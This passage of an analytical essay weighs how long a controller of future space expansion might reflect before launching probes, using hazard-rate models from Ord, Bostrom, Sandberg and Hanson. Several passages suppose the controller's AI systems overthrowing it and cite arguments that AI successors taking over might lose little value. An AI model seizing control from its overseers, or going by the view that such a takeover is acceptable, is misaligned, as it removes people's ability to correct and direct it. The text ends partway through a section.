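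If this is right, a controller would lose nothing by deciding later how to use its galaxies. It would want to leave them unused for hundreds of billions of years anyway, so it could spend 500 years of that wait reflecting on what to do with them. It would still have a reason to collect resources quickly.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that the argument leaves out most of the places where a civilisation could put its waste. Correcting errors produces entropy, or disorder, which Sandberg and colleagues in effect assume has to go into the background radiation. But the universe is full of things that are not yet as disordered as they could be, and these can absorb it. For example, heat flowing from a hotter object to a colder one can drive an engine that clears errors out of a computer's memory and moves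 the disorder into the colder object, until the two temperatures are equal. The number of errors cleared depends on how far from equilibrium the objects started, not on the date.

Bennett and colleagues argue that a civilisation gains nothing by saving its resources before it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every temperature difference within that matter. Once the matter it holds has settled at a single temperature, it can continue operating by trapping colder background radiation in an insulated container and letting heat flow from the matter into the container. It can repeat this as long as it can get more matter. The cooling of the universe is therefore an extra reason to take control of as much matter as possible, even matter that seems useless. Bennett and colleagues say that their model is crude and that a more realistic cosmology might invalidate both arguments.

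Their criticism removes the bonus for waiting to use resources, but the advice to gather them early still holds and is arguably stronger as a result. A controller that finished its reflection after 500 years could start using its galaxies immediately. If it needed longer to think, the matter it had properly secured would still be available.

The condition that matter be properly secured creates a problem for claiming galaxies and leaving them alone. Bennett and colleagues take control to mean preventing matter from running down by itself, and stars run down as they shine into empty space. To stop the loss, probes on guard would have to collect the starlight or take the stars apart, and a controller that hadn't yet decided what was valuable might not want to order either.

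### What the first ships would already decide

Armstrong and Sandberg suggest something close to the lightest possible claim, in which a civilisation with no wish to use the universe might still fill it with "police probes" that stay out of the way and prevent unauthorised changes. Even these probes would need many decisions made in advance, such as whether to take apart a planet that has microbes on it, whether to stop intelligent life from developing or building its own ships, and what to do if no message ever comes from home. Ord points out that a civilisation which meant to bring life to a barren universe might turn to exploration and stewardship if it found life already there. The probes would have to follow some policy on this from the day they arrived.

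The controller could make the first instructions broader. Sandberg and colleagues recommend that a civilisation unsure of its values hedge before it launches, because it may not be able to renegotiate the plan afterwards, and leave room for other theories of value, including those of any aliens it meets. The probes could carry a great deal of information for this purpose. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a gram of diamond could in theory store nearly all the world's data as well as the brain connections of everyone in Britain. Each settlement could then continue reflecting on its values, though settlements might reach different answers.

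A controller also risks losing the obedience of distant settlements. In an earlier model, Hanson argued that colonists who spread in many short hops would evolve towards rapid expansion and leave nothing for later use. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that their probes fly straight to their targets, so there may be as few as two steps between the original culture and its farthest colony, leaving little room for such drift. The probes in *Relativistic Colonization* would be much riskier for a controller, because they would host societies that copied themselves and competed throughout the journey. The essay predicts that this competition would burn much of the universe's matter as rocket fuel. A controller that wanted its orders followed would choose Armstrong and Sandberg's inert probes, even if they filled a galaxy more slowly.

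The controller could seldom check on the ships it sent, whether or not they were inert. Even in a galaxy a billion light years away, it would take two billion years to learn what had happened. No report can return from beyond half the radius of the affectable universe, and the limit is tighter for slower ships. At half the speed of light, the limit is a third of the radius, and only about 30% of the galaxies such ships could settle could ever report. The controller could still send new orders to nearly all of these galaxies. But beyond the limit it couldn't punish disobedience or even find out about it, so people or machines would have to build in obedience before launch, without ever having tested it over such a period.

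These doubts matter because launching early gains so little. A controller that sends its whole fleet 500 years early gains about one part in ten million, but it loses nearly everything if the ships ignore later orders and fill the galaxies with something worthless. If the controller would otherwise have launched with the right instructions after 500 years, launching early is worthwhile only if the chance of such a failure is below about one in ten million. Few engineers would promise that for a machine that must wait billions of years for a message. A fleet launched after the reflection could carry its final instructions, so it would not depend on later orders.

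A smaller launch avoids most of this risk. The controller could reflect at home and, each year, send probes only to the three or so galaxies that are about to pass out of reach. At 40 probes per galaxy, that is 120 probes a year. The controller would otherwise lose those galaxies, so sending probes is worthwhile if the result is better than leaving them empty. By a rough calculation from Ord's figures, the probes would land about 150 billion years from now or later. By then the expansion of the universe will have cut each group of galaxies off from the others, so a settlement that went wrong couldn't spread beyond its group. This plan would save nearly every galaxy that waiting would lose and leave the controller free to decide about the rest. But the rest would stay unclaimed during the reflection, which is safe only if no rival appears and the controller keeps its power.

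## The case that risks during the wait outweigh the lost galaxies

Reflecting for 500 years is useless unless the controller survives and is still in charge at the end. Let the hazard rate, *h*, be the yearly chance that the controller loses all ability to carry out a good expansion. If *h* is 0.01%, the controller's chance of lasting 500 years is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 95%. Waiting therefore reduces the expected value of the future by about 5%. Receding galaxies reduce it by one part in ten million over the same period, so the loss from the hazard is about 500,000 times as large.

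A hazard rate of 0.01% a year would be very low by historical standards, since a regime with that rate would last 10,000 years on average and no state has come close to that. The receding galaxies become the larger loss only if the rate falls below one in five billion a year. At that rate, a regime would last five billion years on average, about as long as the Sun has left to burn.

The higher the risk during the wait, the more the plan must improve to justify waiting. Counting only the galaxies lost at Ord's rate, a 1% better plan would justify a wait of 50 million years. With an annual hazard rate of 0.01%, the same improvement would justify a wait of only 100 years, and a 500-year wait would need an improvement of about 5%. MacAskill's 10,000-year debate would need a plan 2.7 times as good, because the controller would have only a 37% chance of still being there to use it.

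### What could go wrong during the wait

An engineered disease, a war or a natural disaster could kill the controller and everybody else. A coup, a revolt or the controller's own AI systems could take away its power. A rival could launch ships while the controller was still thinking, and settle the stars the controller had meant to use. The controller could also keep its power, but its values could get worse, leading it to carry out a worse plan than its original one.

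When these yearly chances are small, the hazard rate is roughly their sum. A controller that ended all risk of extinction but still faced a 0.01% yearly chance of a coup would have a hazard rate of at least 0.01% a year.

A danger belongs in *h* only if launching would remove it. *Some simple rough estimates of the cost of time lost*, a short online spreadsheet, shows how much this matters. It estimates that we lose about two stars a second to the expansion of space. It assumes far fewer stars than Ord does, but the yearly share lost is again about one part in five billion. It then supposes that humanity faces a 0.5% yearly risk of catastrophe for a century, or 39% in all, and that efforts to reduce the risk could cut it to 0.1% a year, or 9.5% in all. Each second of those efforts would save an expected 27.5 million stars, about 14 million times the number lost to expansion. The spreadsheet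 warns that the risk figures could be wrong by a couple of orders of magnitude, and concludes that a capable AI with good values wouldn't waste even milliseconds.

That is a reason to make the world safe quickly, but not to launch quickly, since a controller could make the world safer and then go on thinking at the lower rate of risk. But even a risk of 0.1% a year adds up. If it persisted and only launching could end it, waiting 500 years would reduce the expected value of the future by 39%.

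### When to stop reflecting

The hazard adds a second yearly cost to *r*, the loss of galaxies, so the controller should stop reflecting sooner. If *Q* is the value of the plan after *T* years of reflection, the expected value of launching then is

*Q* × e^(−(*h* + *r*)*T*).

One more year of reflection raises *Q* by some proportion and shrinks the other factor by a proportion of about *h* + *r*. The controller should therefore stop reflecting when the proportional gain in *Q* from another year falls to about *h* + *r*.

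Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes a similar rule from a model that Binder published in 2021 about when to launch an AI far more capable than humans. In that model, people run a background risk for as long as they wait and a one-off risk when they launch. It is best to launch when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. The chance of a safe launch corresponds to the value of the plan here, and the background hazard corresponds to *h*. The loss of galaxies adds only the term *r*, which is too small to matter unless the controller is almost perfectly safe.

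Suppose the controller's current plan would achieve half of the best possible value, and each year of reflection closes 2% of the remaining gap. Call the gap *g*. It starts at 0.5, and after *t* years it is 0.5 × e^(−0.02*t*). The next year's gain is 0.02 × *g*, and the plan is then worth 1 − *g*, so the proportional gain is 0.02 × *g*/(1 − *g*). This equals *h* + *r* when

*g* = (*h* + *r*)/(0.02 + *h* + *r*).

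The gap takes ln(0.5/*g*)/0.02 years to shrink to that size, and this is the best length of time to wait. With a hazard rate of 0.01%, *g* is 0.0001/0.0201, or about 0.005, and the best wait is about 230 years. With a hazard rate of 1%, *g* is one third and the best wait is about 20 years. With no hazard, *g* is one part in 100 million and the best wait is about 890 years.

| Hazard rate per year | Best wait | Expected value if the controller launches then | Expected value if it waits 500 years |
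|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 890 years | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.0001% | 460 years | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| 0.01% | 230 years | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| 0.1% | 120 years | 84.7% | 60.7% |
| 1% | 20 years | 54.4% | 0.7% |

Launching today would be worth 50% in every row. At a hazard rate of 0.01% a year, a 500-year wait is too long, but it loses only about 2% of the best possible value and is still nearly twice as good as not reflecting. The 500-year wait becomes worse than launching the half-good plan today only when the rate passes about 0.14% a year, because the controller then has less than an even chance of lasting 500 years. If the rate reaches 2%, the controller should skip reflection entirely, because even the first year of reflection gains only 2%.

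A hazard also shortens the 2,400-year wait of a controller that closes half the gap every century. At a hazard rate of 0.01% it should wait about 510 years, almost exactly as long as in the running example, and at 1% it should launch immediately. A faster thinker that closes 10% of the gap each year should wait only about 60 years at a rate of 0.01%, because by then it has little left to learn. Bostrom found the same pattern in his model of when to launch superintelligence, where very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch and the longest waits come in between. His model counts only the interests of people alive now, so his waiting times, typically a few years, don't apply to an impartial maximizer.

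The stopping rule compares gains and risks only one year ahead, so it can give the wrong answer when the danger is about to pass. Suppose the hazard rate is 3% for the ten years after the controller takes power and zero from then on. In the first year, thinking gains 2% and waiting carries a 3% risk, so under the rule the controller should launch at once, for an expected value of 50%. But the controller has a 74% chance of getting through the ten years, after which it can think safely for centuries and launch a nearly perfect plan, so waiting has an expected value of about 74%.

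### Rivals and the nearest stars

A controller starts with no rivals, so a rival launch would mean its monopoly had already failed somewhere. A breakaway settlement might build its own launcher, or an official or AI system might misuse the controller's. A reader commenting on Armstrong's advice in *To reduce astronomical waste* accepted that research should come first for someone who was alone in the universe or could speak for everyone, but said that anyone else who waited would find that less patient people had taken the space right around them.

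Sandberg analysed such a race between two groups starting from the same place. With full information, the group with more resources wins everything, because it can send probes of the same mass to the same targets as its rival and spend its extra energy on speed. This should favour a controller, who by definition starts with far more resources than anybody else. The weaker group can still aim faster probes at fewer targets, or launch early in secret. Once both sides' probes have reached the highest speed that engineering allows, extra resources no longer make them arrive earlier, and the outcome depends on whose probes happen to survive the trip.

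Nearby stars matter in this race mainly as sources of energy for longer trips. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of the solar system's resources sends a probe at 83% of light speed to a target 200 light years away, and it arrives after 240 years. A second group's probe can reach only 55% of light speed and would arrive after 361 years. If the second group first takes over nearby stars and uses their energy for the long trip, its probe arrives after 214 years. To win, it must spend between 7 and 40 years gathering energy. Sandberg calls leaving the nearby stars unclaimed a major strategic mistake by the first group, which could have used its faster probes to take them itself.

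Suppose a rival secretly launched probes at 90% of light speed and the controller noticed ten years later. If the controller then sent ships at 99% of light speed, they would overtake the rival's probes after 99 light years. By Sandberg's figure for the density of stars, about 16,000 stars lie within that distance, and the rival could take any it had sent probes to. Those stars are a trivial share of the reachable universe, but with the energy of thousands of them, the rival could launch towards distant galaxies at the highest possible speed, and the controller could no longer be sure of reaching those galaxies first.

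Taking back stars that others have settled might be impractical. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, argues that even a moderately developed settlement can defend itself for much less than it would cost an invader to capture it, though he allows that long-distance weapons to destroy settlements might be affordable. *Against the Empire* (2008), which doubts that interstellar expansion will ever be cheap, adds that its costs rise enormously once other people hold the sites. An arms race would also use up resources that both sides wanted for something else. If these arguments are right, whoever reaches the nearby stars first will keep them, so even a controller that meant to reflect for centuries would have a reason to occupy them early.

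### If AI successors would expand too

Bostrom's 2003 case for putting safety ahead of speed assumes that a catastrophe loses nearly everything. That would be true of an asteroid that killed everyone and left the galaxies empty, but an AI system that overthrew the controller might settle them itself. If AI successors would fill the galaxies with lives as good as ours, an impartial maximizer would lose nothing from a takeover, and delaying expansion to prevent one would only reduce the number of galaxies settled.

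*The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the usual case for delay looks utilitarian but depends on ethical assumptions that utilitarians need not share. It accepts that a utilitarian could defend delay in other ways, by arguing that AIs might lack the kind of consciousness that gives a life moral value, or that misaligned AIs, meaning those with goals that people didn't intend, might cause immense suffering. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, another post on the forum, challenges the assumption that a future run by misaligned AIs would be worth very little. It attributes this assumption to the popular image of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, based partly on a Twitter poll. It also quotes Christiano's remark that, except in pathological cases like the paperclips, many people feel we should be happy for our AI descendants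 whatever they choose to do.

The conclusion depends on how good the successors' future would be. Suppose a ten-year delay would cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point. At Ord's loss rate, the delay would lose two parts in a billion of what the controller could achieve. If the successors would achieve a share *w* of that, the lower risk gains an expected 1% × (1 − *w*). The delay is worthwhile unless the successors would do as well as the controller to within one part in five million. Nobody could establish that directly, so someone arguing against the delay would have to claim that the successors were as likely to do better as worse, so that the expected difference was zero. Any good reason to expect them to do slightly worse would justify the ten years.

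But this calculation counts only the lost galaxies. If the world also faces a 0.01% yearly risk of extinction from other causes, which the AI could end, ten years of delay loses about 0.1% of the future's expected value. The delay would then be a mistake if the successors would do at least 90% as well as the controller. That is much easier to believe, so the replacement argument is strongest where other dangers are greatest.

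A controller that is waiting in order to reflect, rather than to make AI safer, should draw the opposite lesson and wait longer if a usurper would do something valuable, because a takeover would then lose less value. Suppose the hazard rate is 1%, all of it from AI systems that would achieve 40% of the best possible value. In the worked example, the best wait then rises from 20 years to about 46. The same applies to a human usurper with decent plans. If a usurper's plans were better than the controller's, an impartial maximizer ought to step aside.

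### Hanson's regime that never ends

Hanson's objections to the long reflection, in an October 2021 post, are based on how societies change. Many people make small, correlated choices, and within a few decades these add up to changes that nobody could reverse except at enormous cost. Preventing such changes for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson says it would deserve the name "world government". A controller already has that power, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

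Hanson's other objection also applies to a controller. People would get used to a static world of debate about values, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, any small group could keep it going, and Hanson sees "a very real possibility" that the regime would last forever. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, which Hanson quotes, Stocker asks why people who had kept up a philosophy project for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

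A controller might never end its reflection, even though it could do so without asking anyone. It would spend those centuries among advisers and institutions whose whole purpose was the reflection, and they might never consider the work finished. A permanent wait loses the galaxies just as extinction does, so the controller should include that risk in *h*. If a 500-year reflection has a 10% chance of never ending, that alone adds about 0.02% a year to *h*, twice the hazard rate this section began with.

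A long wait could also make the controller worse at thinking. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises the concern that restrictions on physical progress would undermine people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. In the worked example, this would reduce the 2% that the controller learns each year, and a controller that learned nothing should launch immediately.

Stocker also points out that people who reached the long reflection might regret the decisions that got them there, as we regret the environmental damage done by industry. He doubts that they could undo changes to human nature or certain political reforms. The controller's rise to power could be one of these reforms. Forethought lists both the creation of a permanent world government and the settlement of space among the events that might lock in the future. The controller's rise may therefore already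 have locked in the wrong ruler, even if the controller then waits to avoid choosing a bad plan for the galaxies.

In an online discussion of the post *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one commenter agreed that the reflection sounded rather dystopian but preferred even an endless one to alternatives such as AI destroying humanity or economic competition eroding human values. Others noted that most of human history was far more static than the last two centuries, so people might tolerate a static world better than Hanson expects. Another suggested forbidding only changes that people could not reverse even in principle. Someone replied that this would forbid hardly anything, because with enough effort and coordination people could reverse almost anything short of extinction.

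Someone in the same discussion, defending an unconstrained future, doubted that the limits people would choose after a long reflection would improve the ages that followed. If that is right, reflection gains nothing and a controller shouldn't accept any hazard to pursue it. Hanson himself accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to think longer about especially important decisions. A 20-year reflection, the length recommended in the worked example for a hazard rate of 1%, would be close to this.

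### Making the wait safer

The natural reply to these arguments is that a controller might be extremely secure. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution relying on AI systems might last for millions of years. If the controller could expect to last a million years, the hazard rate would be 0.0001% per year, and the best wait in the worked example would be 460 years. The 500-year wait would then be about right, although the expected loss from the hazard would still be 5,000 times the loss from the lost galaxies.

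However, the controller could be wrong about its security. Suppose it sees a 99% chance that it faces no danger and a 1% chance that its hazard rate is 1% a year. A 500-year wait then reduces the expected value of the future by nearly 1%, about 100,000 times the loss from galaxies that become unreachable. Accepting that loss is easily justified for a plan that might be twice as good, but not for a small refinement to a plan that is already good. Security also conflicts with learning. A regime that protects itself by preserving its original goals exactly and watching everyone who might disagree has probably made it harder to discover that those goals were wrong.

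Expansion has its own dangers. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) discusses an article in which Phil Torres uses theories of international relations and war to argue that settling space could lead to a conflict so catastrophic that, with colonization, "the longer the delay, the better". If he is right, launching replaces some dangers with others, and *h* should include only the difference between them. If life after expansion were more dangerous than life before it, the hazard argument would support waiting. A controller's fleet would start under a single command, which makes early wars less likely. But Sandberg warns that nobody can enforce coordination over very large distances, so bad ground rules, or none, could lead to major waste after the settlements lost contact. A controller could use part of its reflection to write better rules.

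An old argument against Torres is that spreading out makes a species harder to kill. The philosopher David Thorstad has claimed that settling space probably wouldn't reduce the risk of extinction enough to make preventing extinction the overriding priority some people think it is. *Space settlement and the time of perils* replies that humans, like other species, seem more likely to survive if they live in many places. Suppose each of ten settlements has a 10% chance of perishing in the next century, and none can harm another. The chance that all ten perish is one in ten billion. But if any settlement could destroy all the others, more settlements would mean more danger. If each of a hundred settlements had a 1% chance of starting such a disaster, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63%.

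Distance protects settlements from a disease or an ordinary war. It protects them much less from a hostile AI system that can build ships, or from a flaw in software that every settlement runs. A commenter on Hanson's post suggested that a long reflection might increase the risk if most dangers were local and everyone had to stay in one place to think instead of spreading to other star systems.

A controller could take this advice and still reflect, by settling some nearby stars early and leaving the distant galaxies alone until it had decided what to do with them. Backup settlements would reduce the risk of extinction and occupy the stars that a rival would want first. In the worked example, cutting the hazard rate from 1% to 0.1% lengthens the best wait from 20 years to about 120 and raises the expected value from 54% to 85%. So settling the nearest stars early could justify waiting longer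 to settle the rest.

The settlements would protect the controller against values that went wrong at home only if their inhabitants were free to disagree with it. To outlast a disaster that destroyed the controller, they would also have to be able to survive without its help. Settlers with that freedom and independence could also launch their own ships.

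## Why the argument does not move a controller with personal, mortal or near-term aims

Waiting 500 years puts one part in ten million of the galaxies out of reach, no matter who waits. An impartial maximizer counts that share as its loss from waiting. A controller that wanted something for itself, or wanted it soon, would measure its loss differently. It might lose nearly all of what it wanted by waiting 500 years, or none of it.

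The chance of dying and impatience both reduce the value of what the controller is waiting for by a fixed percentage every year. The last column of the table below shows how much reflection would have to improve the outcome to make up for a 500-year wait.

| Yearly chance of death, or yearly discount | Value left after 100 years | Value left after 500 years | Improvement needed to repay 500 years |
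|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.8% | 0.00002% | 4 million times as good |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 65% better |
| 0.07% | 93% | 70% | 42% better |
| Neither, only Ord's loss of galaxies | 99.999998% | 99.99999% | 0.00001% better |

### A controller who expects to die

Suppose the controller wants to enjoy the settled universe in person and doesn't care what happens after its death. Its yearly chance of dying is 3%, a little above the average for a person with 40 years left to live. It would then have about a 5% chance of surviving 100 years of reflection to see the launch, and about a one in four million chance of surviving 500 years.

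An impartial maximizer could die in the second century of its reflection and lose nothing, provided a successor it trusted finished the work and launched the ships. A controller who wants to enjoy the results personally can't hand that over to a successor, so it has to live long enough to see them.

Better health would weaken a mortal controller's reason to launch early, though less than one might expect. Bostrom puts the yearly chance of death for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries at 0.05% to 0.08%. Someone who stayed at 0.07% for life would live about 1,400 years on average and have a 70% chance of surviving a 500-year wait. Launching early wouldn't make this controller any safer, but it would give it more time to enjoy the results. It could expect 1,400 years of benefits if they began today, but only about 980 if they began in 500 years. That 30% loss is three million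 times the share of galaxies that would recede out of reach during the wait.

Such a controller might still reflect for a while, since a new plan could easily turn out 42% better than the one it replaced. In the worked example of the stopping rule, its best wait would be about 135 years, but at a 3% chance of death it should launch at once.

The estimates so far assume that the benefits arrive when the ships leave, which greatly overstates the value of distant galaxies to this controller. A ship travelling at nearly the speed of light would take 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda. To have an even chance of being alive when it arrived, the controller would need a yearly chance of death of about one in 3.6 million, some 2,500 times lower than a healthy 20-year-old's. That may not be impossible, since Bostrom mentions that people who ran as software and kept backup copies might live far longer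 than 1,400 years. But even at that death rate, a 500-year wait would reduce the controller's expected enjoyment by about 0.014%, which is 1,400 times the share of galaxies lost.

A controller with an ordinary healthy body could use only the nearest stars. A ship that had to bring something back within 1,400 years could go no farther than 700 light years. All the stars within that distance are in the Milky Way, so they would not recede while the controller made its plans. Neither the loss of receding galaxies nor the chance to plan better for them would therefore give it a reason to change when it expands.

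### A controller who wants results soon

An actor may discount future goods out of impatience, which economists call pure time preference, or out of a sensible worry that it might not survive to enjoy them. A controller could be impatient even if it expected to live forever, and an AI system could be impatient if its designers had trained it to prefer quick results.

A controller that valued each year's goods 3% less than the previous year's would lose 95% of its plan's value by waiting a century. Even a far more patient controller, with a discount rate of 0.1%, would lose 39% by waiting 500 years, nearly four million times the share of galaxies lost to that delay.

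An impatient controller probably wouldn't send ships to other galaxies at all. At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, something that happens when a ship reaches Andromeda is worth less than the same thing today by a factor of more than 10^1000. Filling every galaxy with happy people wouldn't make up for that. The controller would instead use the same materials for something it could enjoy this decade, and it would have no interest in the galaxies it was losing or in ideas that might improve them.

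Impatience can even produce endless delay. Bostrom describes a person who resolves to go swimming and then balks at the edge of the cold water. A constant discount rate could explain this only if it were about 50% per minute, which is absurd for any other decision. People seem to discount the next few moments steeply and the distant future much more gently, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. Someone who discounts this way can sincerely plan to launch in ten years, then put it off for another ten when the day comes, because the effort is now immediate and the reward is still remote.

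Replacing the people in charge doesn't necessarily end the delay. Bostrom imagines a group of decision-makers who are neither very old nor very ill, and who therefore do best personally by waiting a few decades. By then, a new group in the same position may have replaced them. He thinks competition would usually stop this, and worries more about a single dominant actor or an international body with broad discretion. He was writing about launching superintelligence, but the same could happen with ships. Building a fleet uses resources today, and reaching other galaxies brings no return within anyone's lifetime, so a controller with no rivals could keep postponing the launch forever without ever deciding against it.

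### A controller who could have enough

Many personal wants are easy to satisfy. The controller might want a beautiful estate, interesting company, excellent health and perhaps one or two planets. Bostrom observed in 2003 that Bill Gates did not seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means.

Suppose a controller values having *x* star systems to itself at *x* / (*x* + 1), where 1 is the maximum. One system gives it half the maximum, and a thousand give it 99.9%. With all of the roughly 10²² systems within reach, it would still be one part in 10²² short of the maximum. A 500-year wait that lost one ten-millionth of those systems would reduce the value by about one part in 10²⁹.

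Delay loses very little, but this controller also has almost nothing to gain by waiting. It already has almost everything it wants after the first thousand systems, so a better use of the rest could add at most 0.1%. Under the break-even rule, it is weighing a loss and a gain that are both close to zero. Whether it launched would depend on minor things, such as how much the ships cost or whether it wanted a galaxy named after it.

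A personal controller also doesn't have to worry, as an impartial maximizer would, about filling the galaxies with something worthless, because its own estate would be no worse if its distant settlers spent eternity making paperclips. It can correct most mistakes at home, for example by tearing down a palace it has come to dislike and building another. It should be more careful with changes it couldn't undo, such as editing its own desires, but it could think about those for as long as it liked after launching its ships.

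Some personal aims are not satisfied so quickly. Bostrom also suggested that advanced technology might turn resources into well-being in new ways, by expanding a person's mental capacities and making their life subjectively much longer. He saw no clear reason why the value of these things must drop sharply above some level. A controller that wanted the largest possible mind for the longest possible time might have a use for every star it could get.

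Bostrom considers the "full cup" stance, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond 70 adds little. A 75-year-old controller who took this view would have no reason to hurry, since they would already have had what they wanted from life. Bostrom rejects the stance because people may be mistaking the illness, loneliness and lost abilities that come with old age today for a natural limit on the value of living. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is decent evidence that people of 80 still value another year, but much weaker evidence about whether they would value a thousandth year.

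### What people alive today gain from speed

Even a thoroughly benevolent controller might care only about the people who exist now, and so about how long they live. Such a controller would weigh speed against safety differently from one who counts every possible future life.

Bostrom's 2003 argument for putting safety ahead of speed applies to a total utilitarian. He contrasts the total utilitarian with a person-affecting utilitarian, who has duties mainly to people who already exist or will exist anyway. On the person-affecting view, extinction is bad because of what it does to those people, and the loss of trillions of possible lives does not make it worse.

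A person-affecting utilitarian's priorities depend on whether people alive today could survive long enough to use a large part of the universe. If they couldn't, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then living. Bostrom thought this would be a huge disaster, but one comparable in scale to poverty and disease, so preventing it wouldn't override every other cause. But he also thought it unreasonable to put the chance of radical life extension below about 1%. If people's lives could keep improving with more resources, even a 1% chance of living for billions of subjective years would have enormous expected value. The person-affecting utilitarian should then care a great deal about the speed of technological progress, because people who die of old age before the technology arrives would miss those extra years. These deaths would have to be weighed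 against the risk of a catastrophe that killed everybody.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom returns to this question and works out when humanity should launch superintelligence for the sake of the people alive today. He sets aside considerations he calls "arcane", such as the possibility that we live in a simulation.

He begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left, roughly the difference between global life expectancy of 73 and a median age a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, better medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they live for 1,400 years on average. If it fails, everybody dies immediately. With a probability *x* of failure, launching increases life expectancy when

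(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the threshold would rise to 98.6%. Most of this depends on curing ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%.

Hardly anyone would accept a 97% chance of human extinction on these grounds, and the rule doesn't advise people to accept it if they could get better odds by waiting. Bostrom therefore lets the risk fall over time as safety research progresses. Waiting longer makes the launch safer, but more people die of old age and illness in the meantime. If the risk starts at *p* and falls at a continuous rate *s*, and the yearly death rate is *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after it, the best time to launch is

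(1/*s*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *s*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If this comes out at zero or less, it is best to launch immediately. The table gives some of his results, with no discounting.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | 58 years |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14 years | 36 years |
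| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Most of the waits are under ten years. Longer waits occur only when the launch is very dangerous and safety improves too slowly to remove the danger quickly.

Impatience can lengthen these waits. Most of the reward for launching is centuries of extra life, and a person who discounts the future doesn't value those centuries much. If they died in a failed launch next year, they would still lose nearly the full value of the next few decades, so they prefer to wait until the launch is safer. Bostrom finds that with a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, a 3% discount rate changes the best policy from launching now to waiting 29 years. If the starting risk is 80% and falls by only 0.1% a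 year, the wait grows from nothing to 612 years.

A higher discount rate can lengthen the best wait, but shorten it when life after the launch is much better, because an impatient person also wants the better life to start sooner. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and life after the launch is longer but no better, the best wait is 10.4 years at a discount rate of 1.5%, 11.3 years at 3% and 12.5 years at 5%. If that life is also twice as good, the waits are 7.7, 6.7 and 5.7 years. Even with the better life, someone facing an 80% risk that falls by 0.1% a year should wait longer the more they discount. To predict whether an impatient controller will hurry, one also has to know what it expects to gain and what it might lose.

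People also tend to value a year more when they have few left. Bostrom observes that few of us would toss a coin between doubling our remaining lifespan and dying on the spot. Accounting for this makes the best waits somewhat longer but doesn't change the overall pattern.

The best time to launch also depends on the person. An early launch is better for older and sicker people, who are less likely to survive a long wait, and for people whose lives are miserable, who have less to lose. By the same formula, an 80-year-old with ten years left would increase their life expectancy by accepting any risk below 99.3%. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger ones.

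A selfish controller might take risks that even Bostrom's average person would refuse. In his model, a 97% chance that everybody dies is equivalent to the certain death of a randomly chosen 97% of people, because each person's chances are the same. But a controller might be able to ensure it was among the survivors, and if it cared only about itself, the other deaths wouldn't count against the launch.

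### Whether anybody's aims are really like this

Critics of the paper doubt that people care only about their own lives. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, imagines asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects them to find the question ridiculous, and thinks few would accept even 1%. He also objects that the paper leaves out concern for future generations, which he and many others have, and that it does not mention consent. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

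A controller that needed nobody's agreement could ignore the point about consent. The point about preferences matters more here because it affects how likely a controller is to have purely personal or near-term aims. In the comments on the online version of Bostrom's paper, one reader argued that people put little weight on the distant future in practice. He cited falling birth rates, the way people discount the future when they manage their money, and a survey in which people asked directly about human extinction did not rate it as uniquely bad. Another reader replied that governments plan hundreds of years ahead for nuclear waste. He was also confident that practically any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everybody then alive lived happily.

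Both of them could be right, because someone can care somewhat about the future and much more about the present. Bostrom replied that governments spend far less on nuclear waste and the climate than on amenities for the people they govern today, and may even harm later generations overall by leaving them debts. He also said that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics. He studied it separately because it might be part of a more plausible mixture of views.

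A real controller would probably have mixed aims too. If it cared mostly about itself but a little about everyone who might ever live, its impartial concern would give it a reason to decide carefully about the galaxies, while its self-interest might give it no reason either way. It might then serve itself first and leave the rest undecided, which is a separate question from whether it would hurry.

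### When ageing is no longer a reason to hurry

Bostrom's results don't apply directly to a controller deciding when to expand. In his model, launching superintelligence cures ageing, so more people die with each year of delay. The controller has already launched superintelligence, or is itself a superintelligence. Sending out ships wouldn't cure anything or change its yearly chance of death.

His formula gives an odd result when *m*₀ and *m*₁ are equal. The number inside the logarithm becomes infinite, so the best time to launch never comes. A person whose health would not improve after a risky launch should therefore keep making it safer forever. They have a reason to launch only if they expect life afterwards to be better, not just equally long.

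Bostrom tested a version of this case in which the death rate falls to one in 1,400 a year before superintelligence is launched. The table below shows how long he found it best to wait if superintelligence is available at once and its safety improves very quickly for a few months, then more and more slowly.

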